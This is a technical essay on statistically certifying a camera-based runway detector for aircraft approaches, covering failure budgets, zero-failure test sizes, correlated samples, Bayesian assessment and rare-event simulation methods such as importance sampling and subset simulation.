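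Even a large collection of recorded flights gives little information about rare conditions. According to Durand and colleagues, Xwing's cargo airline makes more than 400 flights a week, or roughly 21,000 approaches a year if each flight has one. A condition that affects one approach in 10,000 would appear about twice in a year's records, too few to establish its frequency. Recorded flights also show how aircraft fly with their present guidance. If pilots switch to the camera only when satellite navigation fails, the relevant approaches are those made where and when it fails, and these may differ from the rest.

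### How much the result depends on the model

Two published evaluations of Xwing's runway detector modeled distance differently. Moss and colleagues used a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, truncated to values from 0 to 4. Durand and colleagues used the same form with a standard deviation of 1.5.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a detector always misses the runway beyond 3 nautical miles and never misses it at shorter distances. The failure probability is then the share of the distribution that lies between 3 and 4 nautical miles. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, this is

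$$p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\Phi(4/\sigma) - \Phi(3/\sigma)}{\Phi(4/\sigma) - \Phi(0)}$$

| Model of distance, 0 to 4 nautical miles | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.26% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 3.8% |
| Uniform | 25% |

Compared with the smaller standard deviation, the larger one makes the same detector's failure probability about 14 times higher, and a uniform model makes it about 95 times higher.

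Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends largely on the operational model and recommend learning it from flight data. But flight data would probably not produce either normal distribution. At a steady speed, an aircraft spends as long between 3 and 4 nautical miles from the runway as in the last mile, so the images it records are spread almost evenly over distance. Moss and colleagues give extra weight to short distances, so their model combines how often a distance occurs with how much a miss at that distance matters.

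The second consideration is clearer as part of the definition of a failed approach. For instance, if the rule requires the system to find the runway by 2 nautical miles, the detector in this example passes every approach, whatever the standard deviation.

A developer can also lower the failure probability by shrinking the domain. For a detector that has exceeded its failure budget, Durand and colleagues suggest that the applicant could switch it on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. The network would be no better, so this is reasonable only if another source of guidance is available until then. The safety assessment would have to include that source.

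### Average and worst-case tests

Even with a correct operational model, a detector can have an acceptable average failure rate and still perform very badly in one condition. In the earlier example of clear air and haze, the detector met the budget of one failure in 10,000 approaches overall but failed on one in 200 approaches through haze.

The European rules for automatic landing deal with this by adding a second test. Under EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), an applicant has to show that unsafe touchdowns are sufficiently rare when all variables, such as wind and landing weight, follow their expected distributions. The applicant then has to show it again with one variable held at its most critical value while the others vary as expected. The acceptable probabilities are:

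| Event | All variables vary ("Average") | One variable at its worst ("Limit") |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Touchdown more than 823 m past the threshold | $10^{-6}$ | Not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m past the threshold | Not applicable | $10^{-5}$ |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m wide runway | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
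| Load above the structural limit | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Bank angle at which a wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

The allowed probability in the worst case is ten times the average one, but for long landings the touchdown limit also moves from 823 m to 914 m. The factor of ten does not apply when the applicant holds a wind variable at its worst value. The allowed probability then depends on the average one and on how often such wind is reported.

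These rules cover landing systems that use radio or satellite-based guidance, so they do not apply directly to a camera. But a safety assessment could use the same pair of tests for a runway detector. With an average budget of $10^{-4}$ per approach, the same factor of ten would allow $10^{-3}$ when one condition is at its worst. The detector in the example of clear air and haze meets the average budget if haze affects 1% of approaches, but it would fail the second test, because its failure probability with haze on every approach is $5 \times 10^{-3}$, five times the limit. EASA also lets applicants use the worst-case figures to assess landings on one particular runway. A detector that fails on one in 100 approaches to a runway would exceed the $10^{-3}$ limit tenfold.

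The second test also makes the result less sensitive to errors in the operational model. If a detector fails on no more than one approach in 1,000 in any kind of weather, its average failure rate cannot exceed one in 1,000, however wrong the assumed weather frequencies are. The detector that has trouble with haze could have an average failure rate as high as one in 200 if haze is more common than assumed.

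EASA also forbids applicants to multiply the failure probability by the proportion of landings that are automatic, which would lower the average by counting landings in which the system played no part. The equivalent rule for a runway detector would be to average only over approaches on which the aircraft uses it.

The worst-case test is harder for a neural network than for a conventional landing system. With wind, engineers can often expect the strongest permitted value to be the worst. A network's worst value may be one runway out of hundreds, or a narrow band of sun angles in the middle of the permitted range, so the tester has to search for it. The test also holds only one variable at its worst, so it may not reveal a problem that occurs only when haze and low sun coincide. A tester could treat each combination as a separate condition, but dividing each of the six position and attitude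 parameters into just five bands gives 15,625 combinations, before adding runways or weather. Each combination would need enough approaches to show a failure probability below one in 1,000.

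## How many approaches a failure budget demands

A tester needs about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure to show that a detector fails on fewer than one approach in 1,000. Repeating this for all 15,625 combinations of position and attitude would take about 47 million approaches. Testing only the average failure rate over the operational model takes far fewer, but the number grows if the failure budget is smaller or if some approaches resemble each other.

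### Tests without a failure

Suppose that a detector fails with probability $p$ on each approach, and that the tester draws the approaches independently from the operational model. The probability of $n$ approaches without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. In a zero-failure test, the detector passes only if it completes all $n$. The tester chooses $n$ so that a detector that fails exactly as often as the budget allows would pass only 5% of the time:

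$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

| Failure budget per approach | Approaches needed | Time at 400 flights a week | Time to simulate on one computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 7.5 weeks | 5 days |
| $10^{-4}$ | 29,956 | 75 weeks | 52 days |
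| $10^{-5}$ | 299,572 | 14 years | 1.4 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | about 30 million | 1,440 years | 142 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | about 3 billion | 144,000 years | 14,200 years |

The flying times use the rate that Durand and colleagues report for Xwing's cargo airline, with one approach per flight. The simulation times assume that each approach lasts 150 seconds and runs in real time. Simulated approaches are easy to run in parallel, so 1,000 computers could run the 30 million needed for a budget of $10^{-7}$ in 52 days.

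If the detector passes, the budget becomes a 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that this means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the true failure rate were above the bound. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% probability of meeting the budget. If a developer submitted only detectors that exceed the budget, a few could still pass, and the probability that any of those met the budget would be zero.

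Higher confidence is fairly cheap. For a budget of $10^{-4}$, a 99% bound takes 46,050 approaches, about half as many again.

### Allowing some failures

A zero-failure test rejects many good detectors. One that fails half as often as the budget allows has a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a detector needs a failure probability 58 times lower than the budget.

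The tester can reduce this risk to the developer by running more approaches and accepting a few failures. The upper bound $p_U$ after $k$ failures in $n$ approaches is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i} (1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. With $k = 0$ it reduces to the zero-failure formula. For a budget of $10^{-4}$ it gives the following tests:

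| Failures allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 77% | over 99% |

A detector that fails at exactly the permitted rate has a 5% chance of passing each of the five tests. A detector that fails less often is more likely to pass a longer test than a shorter one. If a developer expects a failure rate of a tenth of the budget, allowing one or two failures makes the detector much more likely to pass. A developer who expects a rate of half the budget needs a very long test to have a good chance of passing.

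With more data, a network can pass with an observed failure rate closer to the limit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises stop signs. Testing must show with 99.99% confidence that the network misses at most 0.2% of signs. With 100,000 test images, it passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs, an observed miss rate of just under 0.15%.

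The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting. If a detector fails once in a planned zero-failure test, the tester might extend the test to 47,400 approaches and allow one failure. A detector that fails at the permitted rate has a 5% chance of passing under either plan alone, but a 7.6% chance if the tester can switch from the first plan to the second.

### Approaches that share a day, a runway or a camera

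These formulas apply to independent approaches, and a dataset can contain far fewer approaches than images. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images as a certification set for their detector, all from only nine flights. If the detector completed all nine without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability per flight would be 28%. Treating the images as independent would give a bound below 0.1%, but that bound would apply to the miss rate per image, and images from the same flight are not independent.

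Failures can also be correlated across approaches. An airline with 400 flights a week, or about 57 a day, would take about 525 days to make the 29,956 approaches required for a budget of $10^{-4}$. Suppose the detector fails on every approach on certain days, perhaps because of unusual regional haze, and never fails on other days. The test then has only 525 chances to reveal the problem. If no failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.57%, which is 57 times the budget.

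An effective sample size expresses this loss. It is the number of independent approaches that would give about as much information as the ones in the test. If the approaches come in groups of $m$, a standard estimate is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two approaches in the same group. When failures are rare, $\rho$ is roughly the probability that one approach fails given that another in its group has failed. It is 1 in the example, so the effective size is 525. If the detector failed on only half of the approaches on a bad day, the effective size would be about 1,030, and if it failed on a tenth of them, about 4,500.

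If a test produces no failures, the tester can't estimate $\rho$ directly. The tester could measure something that varies from approach to approach, such as the longest interruption in guidance, and check whether approaches on the same day have similar values. This could reveal that performance depends on the day, although failures may cluster more strongly than small interruptions do.

Whether repeated approaches to the same runway are a problem depends on what the developer wants to claim. Xwing trained its detector on all the runways where it expected to use it, including those at its airline's 65 airports. If the claim covers only those runways, the tester can visit each in proportion to its traffic, and repeated visits are legitimate. If the claim covers runways the aircraft has never visited, the number of different runways matters more than the number of approaches. If failure depended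 entirely on the runway, 30,000 successful approaches to 65 runways would give an upper bound of 4.5% on the failure probability at a new one. Similarly, 30,000 approaches with one camera provide a sample of only one camera.

A simulator can avoid most of this by drawing a new runway, day and camera for each approach. But every simulated approach still uses the same image generator, so running more of them does not reveal the generator's mistakes.

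### Bounds that take millions of samples

Some methods for testing neural networks use a much larger sample for the same tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, gives a sample size for estimating a probability to within $\epsilon$ with at most a probability $\beta$ of a larger error:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 184 million samples, 6,200 times as many as the zero-failure test. It has to hold for any failure probability, including one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. Results vary much less when failures are rare, and the exact bound accounts for this.

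*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that checks how often a network's output stays within a permitted region. One of its methods uses a sample size derived from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which has the same form as Hoeffding's. In the paper's example, a tolerance of 0.001 with 99.9% confidence requires 3,800,452 samples. Another method needs 12,510 samples to find a region that contains at least 99.9% of outputs, with the same confidence. A zero-failure test of a region fixed in advance would need 6,905.

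The DKW inequality requires more samples than the exact binomial bound, but it bounds the whole distribution at once. A tester could record the longest interruption in guidance on each approach and then estimate how often it exceeds one second, two seconds or any other limit. The estimates would remain valid even if the tester chose the limit after seeing the results, whereas the exact bound holds only for a definition of failure chosen beforehand. The DKW inequality requires too many approaches at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but only 18,445 at a tolerance of 1%. Hoeffding's inequality is also useful for averages of scores between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between detected and true boxes, because the exact binomial bound applies only to counts of passes and failures.

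### The case against proving very low failure rates by testing

Two papers from 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours between failures on average, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would not be enough to distinguish this system reliably from one ten times worse. Butler and Finelli calculated that the test would have to run until the third failure to keep the risks of rejecting the good system or accepting the bad one small, which would take 342 years with 10,000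 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a successful test says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they showed that the probability of running for a further time $t$ without failure, after a failure-free time $t_0$, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

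After a failure-free period, the chance of another equally long one is therefore only one half. A runway detector that had completed 30,000 approaches without a failure would have an even chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000.

The $3/p$ rule also applies to cars, with miles in place of approaches. Human drivers' crashes cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

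These arguments are strongest at failure rates of $10^{-7}$ and below. Butler and Finelli call rates between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ per hour moderate, and testing against a budget of $10^{-4}$ per approach would take 75 weeks of flying, which is slow but possible. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidance for nuclear power stations never assumed a failure probability better than $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software. Designers who needed a lower overall risk had to provide other protection. A runway detector with a budget of $10^{-4}$ and a separate source of guidance follows the same principle.

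Simulation weakens the objection about time. Butler and Finelli considered testing software faster than it runs in service, and calculated that a program that receives one input a month could be tested to $10^{-9}$ in 16 days at a tenth of a second per input. They rejected the method for flight-control software, which handles many inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity. A runway detector also handles several images a second, but a tester can run separate approaches on separate computers. Running three billion approaches on 10,000 computers would take about 17 months. But the result would apply only to simulated approaches, so the developer would still have to show that real ones give the same failure rate.

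Using several detectors does not remove the need for a large test either. A tester can show with 299 successful approaches that a detector fails less than 1% of the time. If two such detectors failed independently, both would fail on fewer than one approach in 10,000. But a scene that is hard for one network is likely to be hard for another, especially if developers trained both on similar images. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program received a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The tester therefore has to count joint failures, and showing that these occur on fewer than one approach in 10,000 again takes 29,956 approaches.

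### What earlier evidence can add

All these calculations ignore what the developer knew before the test. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would develop a self-driving car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety, so the useful question is how much that confidence increases with driving. Bayesian inference can answer this question. The assessor describes the initial uncertainty about the failure probability as a distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the detector meets its budget, which the classical confidence bound does not.

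The difficulty is choosing the prior. An assessor might be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is below $10^{-5}$", but not a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only such partial statements. Of the priors that agree with them, it uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic case. The assessor has a prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering target $\epsilon$, which is stricter than the required bound $b$. The least favourable prior places probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ approaches without a failure, the confidence that the detector meets the bound is then

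$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For a runway detector with a budget of $10^{-4}$ and an engineering target of $10^{-5}$, this gives:

| Prior confidence in the target | Failure-free approaches needed for 95% confidence in the budget |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who begins with 80% confidence can use over 40% fewer approaches than the classical test requires, but one who begins with 50% needs slightly more. In the last row, the assessor is already 95% confident that the detector is ten times better than required, so testing is unnecessary.

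The prior therefore has to rest on evidence about the detector itself. A good development process could provide some, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short track record justifies little confidence in the next product. If all $n$ products of a process have succeeded, and the assessor began with no view of the process, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 90% after eight successes. This formula applies only if the new product is similar to the earlier ones and someone has shown that those all met the same low failure rate, which few developers of runway detectors could do.

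Doubt about whether test runs are independent can make a long successful test less convincing. Salako and Zhao allow the result of one run to depend on the result of the run before it, and find that success can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if that confidence was too low at the start. As an extreme example, suppose that a detector always fails with one camera in 1,000 and never fails with the others, and the tester uses a single camera. The detector has a 99.9% chance of passing, however long the test is. A good detector that fails independently on one approach in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 approaches without a failure. Completing that many without a failure is therefore better evidence for the camera-dependent detector than for the good one.

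A tester who allows some failures should also record whether each one was a missed runway or a false detection. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that an assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records, even when trying to interpret them cautiously.

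### Pooling easy and hard conditions

Most of these Bayesian methods count all miles or approaches equally. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this "black-box" treatment can be too optimistic because it ignores the conditions in which the testing took place. Popov instead estimates an accident rate for each condition and weights it by how often that condition occurs. Both the rates and the frequencies are uncertain.

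In a made-up example, a fleet of self-driving cars covers 500 miles in five kinds of conditions without an accident. The assessor had expected 10% of the miles to be in the worst conditions, but the actual share is 25%. Popov's model updates both the accident rates and the shares. The expected accident rate in the worst conditions falls from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles, but the expected share of miles in those conditions rises from 10% to 23%. The overall expected rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles, even though no accident occurred.

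The models lead to different levels of confidence that the overall rate is no more than three accidents per 1,000 miles:

| Assessment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 82% |
| Black-box model with a complete prior | 91% |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 93% |
| Popov's model with separate conditions | 76% |

CBI gives more confidence here than even the black-box model with a complete prior, because Popov's calculation assigns the assessor's 82% prior confidence to a rate of one accident per 1,000 miles, while the complete prior gives only 3% confidence in a rate that low. If the 82% were assigned to three accidents per 1,000 miles instead, CBI would leave the confidence at 82%. That is still higher than in Popov's model, so CBI does not protect against the error of pooling the miles.

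But the increase in the expected accident rate comes entirely from treating the test miles as evidence about future driving. If the shares stay at their original expected values, the same 500 miles reduce the expected rate from 2.3 to about 2.0 per 1,000. The shares should be updated if ordinary customers chose the routes, because their journeys are evidence about future use, but not if a test team chose difficult roads. In simulation, the tester chooses the mix of approaches, so that mix should not affect the operational model.

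Popov also shows how strongly failures affect CBI. With two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI's confidence that the rate is no more than two per 1,000 falls from 54% to 0.003%, while the confidence from Popov's model falls only from 36% to 34%. The drop is so large because CBI's least favourable prior changes with the results. After two accidents, this prior places all the assessor's prior confidence on an accident rate so low that two accidents would be almost impossible. The result is conservative but of little use for deciding whether a system that has failed twice is good enough.

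The disagreement comes from how much each model assumes success in one condition reveals about another. A black-box model counts a successful mile on an empty motorway as equally good evidence about city streets and motorways. Popov's model treats it as no evidence about accident rates on city streets, and Popov acknowledges that this independence is a strong assumption. A runway detector probably falls somewhere between the two. Success under a high sun may be some evidence about a slightly lower sun, but it is much weaker evidence about haze.

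### Retraining and reused tests

A test result applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Suppose a detector succeeds on 20,000 approaches and fails on the next, and the developer then retrains it with images similar to those from the failed approach. The 20,000 successes came from the old network, and retraining may have introduced new failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

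Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary programs, which a bad repair could make worse by any amount. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. Salako and Muhammad list newer methods that carry some evidence over from one version to the next, but those for changed vehicles rely on assumptions about improvement, which would themselves need evidence for a retrained network.

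A developer might instead try to extrapolate from a series of improving versions. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The most frequent faults had appeared early, so each further improvement took proportionally more testing.

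Testing many versions also raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If a developer submits ten versions that all fail at the permitted rate, and each gets a new zero-failure test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the tester can allow each version only a 0.5% chance of passing. For a budget of $10^{-4}$, this raises the length of each test from 29,956 to about 53,000 approaches.

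In simulation, the tester can draw new approaches for every version of the network. Recorded flights are harder to replace, so a developer may want to reuse them. Reusing them is safe only if very little information from the test gets back to the people training the network. If they learn which approaches failed, they can train on those images until the network passes, and the result is then weak evidence of how it performs on other approaches.

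If the developers learn only whether each version passed or failed, and stop at the first pass, the tester can test all ten versions on the same approaches with the same 0.5% limit. Every result before the first pass is a fail, so the developers cannot use the results to fit a version to the particular images in the test.

Durand and colleagues propose a less strict rule. A separate team keeps the certification images and returns the evaluation results to the engineers. To avoid fitting the network to the certification set, the engineers may not retrain on the failed cases, but they may be told the general characteristics of the failures. This helps them improve the detector, but a message such as "it fails when the sun is low" also describes the certification set, and engineers who act on it have begun to fit the network to that set. The correction for ten attempts no longer covers this,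 so the final version needs to be tested on approaches that played no part in its development.

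## Finding rare failures with fewer simulated approaches

A zero-failure test can show that a detector's failure probability is below a limit, but estimating the probability itself takes many more approaches. In plain Monte Carlo sampling, the tester draws $n$ approaches from the operational model and uses the share that fail as the estimate. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, give the relative standard error of this estimate, which is the typical size of its error divided by the true probability:

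$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_{\text{fail}}}{n\,p_{\text{fail}}}}$$

If the failure probability is $10^{-4}$, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million simulated approaches, of which about 100 fail. At 150 seconds each, they would take one computer almost five years. Rare-event methods aim for the same precision with fewer approaches by making failures more common in the sample and then correcting the estimate to account for this.

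### Weighting an unrepresentative sample

Importance sampling draws approaches from a proposal distribution $q$ instead of the operational model $p$. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ in the definition of the failure probability:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\, p(x) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)$$

The sum on the right is an average over the proposal, so the tester can draw approaches $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$ and calculate

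$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i)\, w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. If the proposal produces a condition 50 times as often as it occurs in service, each failure in that condition counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure possible under the operational model.

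The detector described earlier fails on one in 200 approaches in haze, which affects 1% of approaches, and on one in 100,000 in clear air. If the tester draws half of the sample from approaches in haze, each failure in haze has a weight of 0.02 and each failure in clear air has a weight of 1.98. A relative standard error of 10% then takes about 570,000 approaches, compared with 1.7 million for plain sampling. The saving is only threefold because failures in clear air are still very rare in the sample, and each one changes the estimate a lot. To save more, the tester needs to know more precisely which approaches fail.

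The ideal proposal is the distribution of failures themselves:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\, p(x)}{p_{\text{fail}}}$$

Every approach drawn from this proposal fails and has a weight of exactly $p_{\text{fail}}$, so a single draw would give the probability without error. Nobody can use the proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown probability and requires knowing every failure in advance. But the tester can aim for a proposal that covers all the failures in proportion to how often they occur in service.

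*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) notes that even a well-chosen proposal can produce extreme weights. The length of an approach makes this worse. If the proposal changes the random disturbances in each image, the weight of an approach is the product of the ratios for all its images. A ratio of just 1.01 in each of 900 images gives a weight of about 7,700. The tester can avoid this by changing only a few conditions that last the whole approach, such as light and haze. Everything else keeps its operational frequency and cancels out of the weight.

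### Reaching rare failures in stages

The cross-entropy method and subset simulation both approach the distribution of failures through events that are less rare. They need a score that measures how close each approach came to failing. Suppose that an approach fails if the detector misses the runway in more than ten images in a row, and that the score is the longest run of misses. The cross-entropy method then works as follows:

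1. Draw 1,000 approaches from the operational model and score them.
2. Find the score that the worst tenth reach, say three misses in a row, and treat it as a temporary definition of failure.
3. Fit a new proposal to the worst tenth.
4. Draw 1,000 approaches from this proposal. More of them have long runs of misses, so the temporary threshold rises, perhaps to six.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches eleven misses. Then draw a fresh sample from the last proposal and use its weights to estimate the failure probability.

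In the third step, the tester chooses from a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means and widths. If $\nu$ stands for the adjustable parameters, $s$ for the score and $\gamma_t$ for the threshold at stage $t$, the choice is

$$\nu_t = \arg\max_{\nu} \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{s(x_i) \ge \gamma_t\}\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i; \nu_{t-1})}\, \ln q(x_i; \nu)$$

This fit selects the proposal distribution that makes the worst approaches most probable, after weighting them to match their frequency in service. It also minimises the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the proposal and the ideal distribution for that threshold. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes an improved version that replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that all 1,000 approaches contribute to the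 fit instead of only the worst 100.

Subset simulation writes the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Here $F_1$ is a fairly common event, such as three misses in a row, each later event is a rarer subset of the one before, and $F_m$ is failure itself. If every factor is 0.1, four stages give a failure probability of $10^{-4}$. As *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) explains, the factors are large compared with the failure probability, so the tester can estimate each one from a much smaller sample. With independent approaches at every stage, about 3,600 per stage, or 14,400 in total instead of a million, would give a relative standard error of 10%.

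The hard part is drawing approaches that already exceed a threshold. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) describes an algorithm in which the tester sorts the scores and sets the threshold so that a fixed share of approaches, such as the worst tenth, exceed it. Each of these approaches then starts a Markov chain, in which each new approach is a small random variation of the last. The tester rejects variations that fall below the threshold and some that are less common under the operational model.

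Neighbouring approaches in a chain resemble each other, so a real test needs more than 14,400 approaches. Small variations also make sense only for some conditions, such as the sun's elevation. Switching runways is not a small variation, so a chain may never leave the runway where it started.

### Scores that guide the search

Neither method works if each test returns only a pass or a fail. When all of the first 1,000 approaches pass, they have the same score, and there is no worst tenth to build on. For this reason, Moss and colleagues ruled out the cross-entropy method for their runway detector. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, describes a perfect score, which is the probability of eventual failure given what has happened so far. But at the start this score is the failure probability itself,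 so computing it would already solve the original problem.

A runway detector offers several imperfect scores:

| Score | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the detected and true boxes | Falls gradually as the box drifts off the runway | Is zero whether the box is just beside the runway or miles away, and can be high when the corners are wrong |
| Confidence | Falls before it crosses the detection threshold | Can be high for a road that looks like a runway, so a search for low confidence avoids such errors |
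| Corner error | Relates directly to the error in the aircraft's position | Has no value if the detector finds nothing, and the same error in pixels matters more at a distance |

The tester also has to combine the single-image scores in a way that matches the definition of a failed approach. An approach with 148 seconds of confident detections and a two-second gap has a high average confidence, but it fails because the gap contains 12 images. A better score takes the highest confidence in the true runway within every group of eleven consecutive images, and then the lowest of these values. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, this score is below 0.7 exactly when the detector misses the runway in eleven images in a row.

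*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) shows that favouring high scores makes failures more common only if failures tend to score higher than successes. Even then, the score can lead a search to rare failures and away from more common ones. Kinnear and DiazDelaO give an example with two inputs, $u$ and $v$, which both follow a standard normal distribution. The system fails if $u$ exceeds 4 or $v$ exceeds 5. Failures through $u$ are about 110 times as common, but the score barely changes with $u$ until $u$ passes 3.5, while it moves quickly towards failure as $v$ rises to 2. In the early stages, the samples that score closest to failure therefore tend to have a high $v$, and the search moves towards the rarer failures. A run that finds only these gives an estimate about 110 times too low.

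Something similar could happen with a runway detector. Haze might lower its confidence gradually on many approaches, while glare on one type of runway surface makes it fail suddenly within a narrow range of sun angles. A search guided by confidence would concentrate on the haze rather than the glare.

### A confident false pass

Missing a group of failures matters most if that group puts the detector over its budget. Suppose a detector fails in two regions of its operational domain, region A with probability $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and region B with probability $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. Its true failure probability is then $2 \times 10^{-4}$, twice the budget of $10^{-4}$. The search has found A but not B. It produces a proposal that puts half its probability on A and one millionth on B, and keeps the operational proportions within each region.

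The tester draws 10,000 approaches. About 5,000 fall in A, each with a weight of $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, and together they contribute $6 \times 10^{-5}$ to the estimate. The probability that none falls in B is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

In these 99% of runs, the only visible uncertainty comes from the number of approaches that fall in A. The 95% confidence interval is therefore $6 \times 10^{-5}$ plus or minus 2%, well within the budget, so the tester passes a detector that fails twice as often as allowed.

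In nearly all the remaining runs, one approach falls in B. Its weight of 140 raises the estimate to about 1.4%, or 70 times the true value. These rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, so the average over many runs is correct, but this doesn't help a tester who makes only one run. Drawing more approaches can make the result more misleading. With 100,000 approaches, about 90% of runs still miss B and underestimate the probability, while the interval narrows to plus or minus 0.6%.

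Plain sampling would need 500,000 approaches here to reach a relative standard error of 10%, while this proposal would need 49 million.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove a general condition for the sample size. For almost all failures, the sample must be much larger than the failure's share of all failures in service divided by how often the proposal draws it. Region B accounts for 70% of failures, and the proposal draws it once in a million approaches, so its ratio is 700,000. The ratio for region A is only 0.6. A sample of 10,000 is therefore ample for A but far too small for B. However, the tester can calculate the ratio only for failures that the search has found.

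Published experiments contain milder versions of this error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on a problem with two important failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of them and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though their apparent relative error was usually below 5%. A method closely related to subset simulation gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method performed well with two normal distributions.

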